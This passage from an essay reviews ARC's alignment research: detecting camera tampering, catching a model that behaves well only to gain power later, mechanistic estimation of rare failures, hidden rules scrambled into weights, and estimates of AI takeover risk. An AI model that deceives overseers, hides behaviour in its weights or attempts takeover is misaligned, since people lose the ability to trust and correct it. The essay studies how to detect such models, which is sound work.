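Matolcsi's main worry is false alarms. Suppose a robber sends a swarm of nanobots to grab the diamond, and the AI builds its own swarm and shoots them down, so that the diamond falls back into place. Matolcsi doubts that anyone can define the "usual reason" for the diamond staying in the vault in a way that includes this case but excludes tampering. He expected an alarm whenever a robber brought a slightly different drill, while his colleagues thought it would take something more outlandish. He wasn't sure they really disagreed, because nobody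 had an algorithm to disagree about.

ARC's answer was that tampering is fragile. If you delete half the actions from an honest plan, a thief may get the diamond, but the cameras will still all show the same outcome. Deleting half the actions from a plan to tamper with the cameras may leave one camera showing the diamond and another showing an empty pedestal. Redwood's detector for faked profits relied on similar evidence from failed tampering.

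Matolcsi thought this was clever but saw several gaps. An AI could hire people to do the tampering, and half of that plan might fail instead of producing a contradiction. An honest AI might also look as if it had tampered. If a robber attacks every camera and the AI defends them all, deleting half its actions leaves some cameras working and others hacked. ARC acknowledged it had no solution to this last problem.

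He was also unsure that the method would catch a model that behaves well only to gain power later. When such a model attacks, it arguably acts for its usual reason, since its good behaviour served the same goal. ARC had hoped to distinguish the attack from the good behaviour by examining the model's reasons more closely. During training, the model's answers vary with its beliefs about the world, but its decision to answer honestly stays fixed. In an attack, that decision changes. Whether this difference is enough depends on how finely an explanation separates the model's reasons, and ARC had no algorithm that could settle the question.

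Matolcsi worried most about where explanations should stop. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did, and there is nothing more to explain inside the network. But if a method can leave that unexplained, it might also leave "the model behaves well when asked to" unexplained and miss any deception behind it. In 2025, ARC planned to give the search for explanations a limited budget and a score that rewarded explaining the important things first. Matolcsi didn't see how anyone could design such a score. He put the chance that the ambitious plan would work at about 0%, while his colleagues usually said 10–20%.

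Christiano replied in 2026, after returning to ARC, that ARC now intends to explain everything that follows from computation alone, such as how much a chess program's chance of winning falls when it loses its queen. He said ARC will accept brute facts only about data from the outside world, and will prefer simple ones. "Obama follows Barack" is simple, but "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so it shouldn't be accepted as a brute fact.

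This is a clearer answer than ARC had in 2025, but it makes the task much larger. Christiano agrees that it moves the difficulty to an earlier stage, where ARC has to explain entire networks. He also says that separating facts about the data from facts about the network will still take real work. The reply doesn't say how to distinguish the nanobots from tampering.

### Beating random sampling

The plan has changed since Matolcsi left. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one ARC researcher's personal account, lists anomaly detection as an optional part of the plan. He writes that the idea sounds sensible in English but nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. He can't explain how it would work and doesn't think anyone else at ARC can. Some of his colleagues are still optimistic, but ARC has mostly deprioritized it.

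ARC now focuses on estimating how a network behaves without relying on examples of its behaviour. The usual method is random sampling, or running the network on many inputs and counting what happens. Sampling is poor at finding rare failures. If a network fails on one in a billion inputs, a million runs have only about a 0.1% chance of including a failure.

Sometimes a calculation can do better. Suppose an alarm sounds when the sum of many independent, normally distributed inputs is more than six standard deviations above its average. We can calculate from the normal distribution that this will happen about once in a billion times, even if nobody has ever heard the alarm.

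ARC calls such an estimate *mechanistic* when it never relies on the assumption that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. ARC conjectures that for any type of network and any desired precision, some mechanistic estimate does at least as well as sampling, on average over random networks of that type. It calls this conjecture the *matching sampling principle*.

The best evidence so far comes from multilayer perceptrons, a basic type of network in which each layer of artificial neurons feeds the next. If $\theta$ stands for a network's weights and $f_\theta(x)$ for its output on an input $x$, the task is to estimate the average output

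$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)}\, f_\theta(x)$$

when the inputs are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. ARC's algorithm starts from known statistics of the inputs, such as their mean and variance. It works out the corresponding statistics for the first layer, uses those to work out the second, and continues to the output. For the same average error, this takes less computation than sampling. Including more detailed statistics makes the estimate more accurate for most weights.

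This is a real mathematical result, but the error is an average over networks with random weights. Training gives a network structure that random weights almost never have, and any deception would be part of that structure. ARC hopes to describe the structure to its estimator as a kind of advice. The researcher says ARC doesn't yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of this, and that continued failure would be a huge red flag.

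Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no feasible analysis of its code reveals more than its outputs would. In 2022, ARC used such scrambling against contest entries that tried to recognize a human simulator by its internal structure. In the worst case, scrambling would also defeat ARC's own plan if ARC had only a finished network to work with. The weights could contain a hidden rule such as "lie about the diamond on one particular day", and nobody could find it by studying them.

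ARC therefore wants to watch training and record each piece of structure as it forms, since examining the finished model might not reveal it. Developers often start from a model they trained earlier, so ARC might have to ask them to train a new one from scratch.

If ARC's agenda fully succeeded, developers would use the records of training to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe, without first having to see one, and then train the model to lower that estimate. But ARC has spent very little time on realistic inputs, and the researcher thinks the most neglected part of the agenda is the question of what to align a model to.

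That question leads back to ontology identification. In the discussion of *Returning to ARC*, Christiano explains that an estimator would never report that a model was trying to take over. But someone could use it to estimate how likely an investigation would be to find something horribly wrong, and that estimate should rise sharply when a takeover begins. It wouldn't rise if the takeover would also fool the investigators, which is the problem of the perfect fake again. To solve that, ARC would have to refer to the causes of what people observe, for instance by defining the diamond's presence as whatever produces certain regular patterns in the observations. Christiano has some thoughts about why this should work, but he says they are far from complete and has left this work for a later phase.

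### Reading the record

Christiano describes ARC's plan as two bets. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation. If simulated billiard balls keep ending up on one side of the table, for example, someone will eventually work out why. He thinks this is very likely true of neural networks too. The second is that explaining a behaviour isn't much harder than finding it, so that one process like gradient descent could search for explanations while another trains the network. He gives this less than even odds.

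He gives ARC roughly a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers obsolete. He estimates that its work over the next few years might reduce the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%. He considers this exceptionally good for one project, but still wants the large majority of alignment work to go into scientific understanding. If the technical bet is wrong, he sees a significant chance of finding out within six to twelve months. ARC can't yet explain even the simplest trained networks to its own standard. It would consider it a huge milestone to explain AlgZoo, a collection of tiny networks for tasks such as finding the second-largest number in a list.

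The programme hasn't achieved its stated goal. A later reviewer of ARC's 2021 announcement noted that ELK was still an open problem, and valued the episode partly for showing how quickly such research moves. But this lack of success is consistent with the early forecasts. If the chance of major progress had stayed at 25% each year, regardless of earlier results, there would be about a 24% chance of five years without any. Someone who counts nothing since 2021 as major progress should be disappointed but not very surprised.

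The effort was small. ARC had two people at the start of 2022, while Arb Research counted more than 500 working on iterative alignment in 2025. It's unclear whether more people would have solved the problem. The contest brought in 197 proposals, and most repeated ideas that ARC already had. But two months of part-time work by outsiders is weak evidence of what a large field could do in five years.

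The contest gives some support to the complaint that the standard is too strict. ARC rejected several strategies because of stories that it admitted needed extra pessimistic assumptions, and for one strategy it wasn't sure that the bad reporter was computationally possible. Someone who only wanted a method that usually works would have had good reason to try these strategies on real models. The strictness was sometimes useful for ARC's purposes. Because a network's weights could be scrambled, a method that sees only the finished network can't work in every case, and ARC learned from this what further information to look for. But its clearest positive result is about average networks, and ARC still has to extend it to the unusual ones that training produces.

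ARC's changes of plan are the best evidence that the problem is hard. ARC began by looking for a penalty that would favour an honest reporter. It then needed a definition of explanation, and now it is trying to explain whole networks before it returns to the diamond example. Each change followed from a specific difficulty, and Friedl's theorem about feedback on behaviour independently supports looking inside the network. But ARC hasn't produced a test case that makes ELK itself look impossible, which it would also have accepted as a result in 2021.
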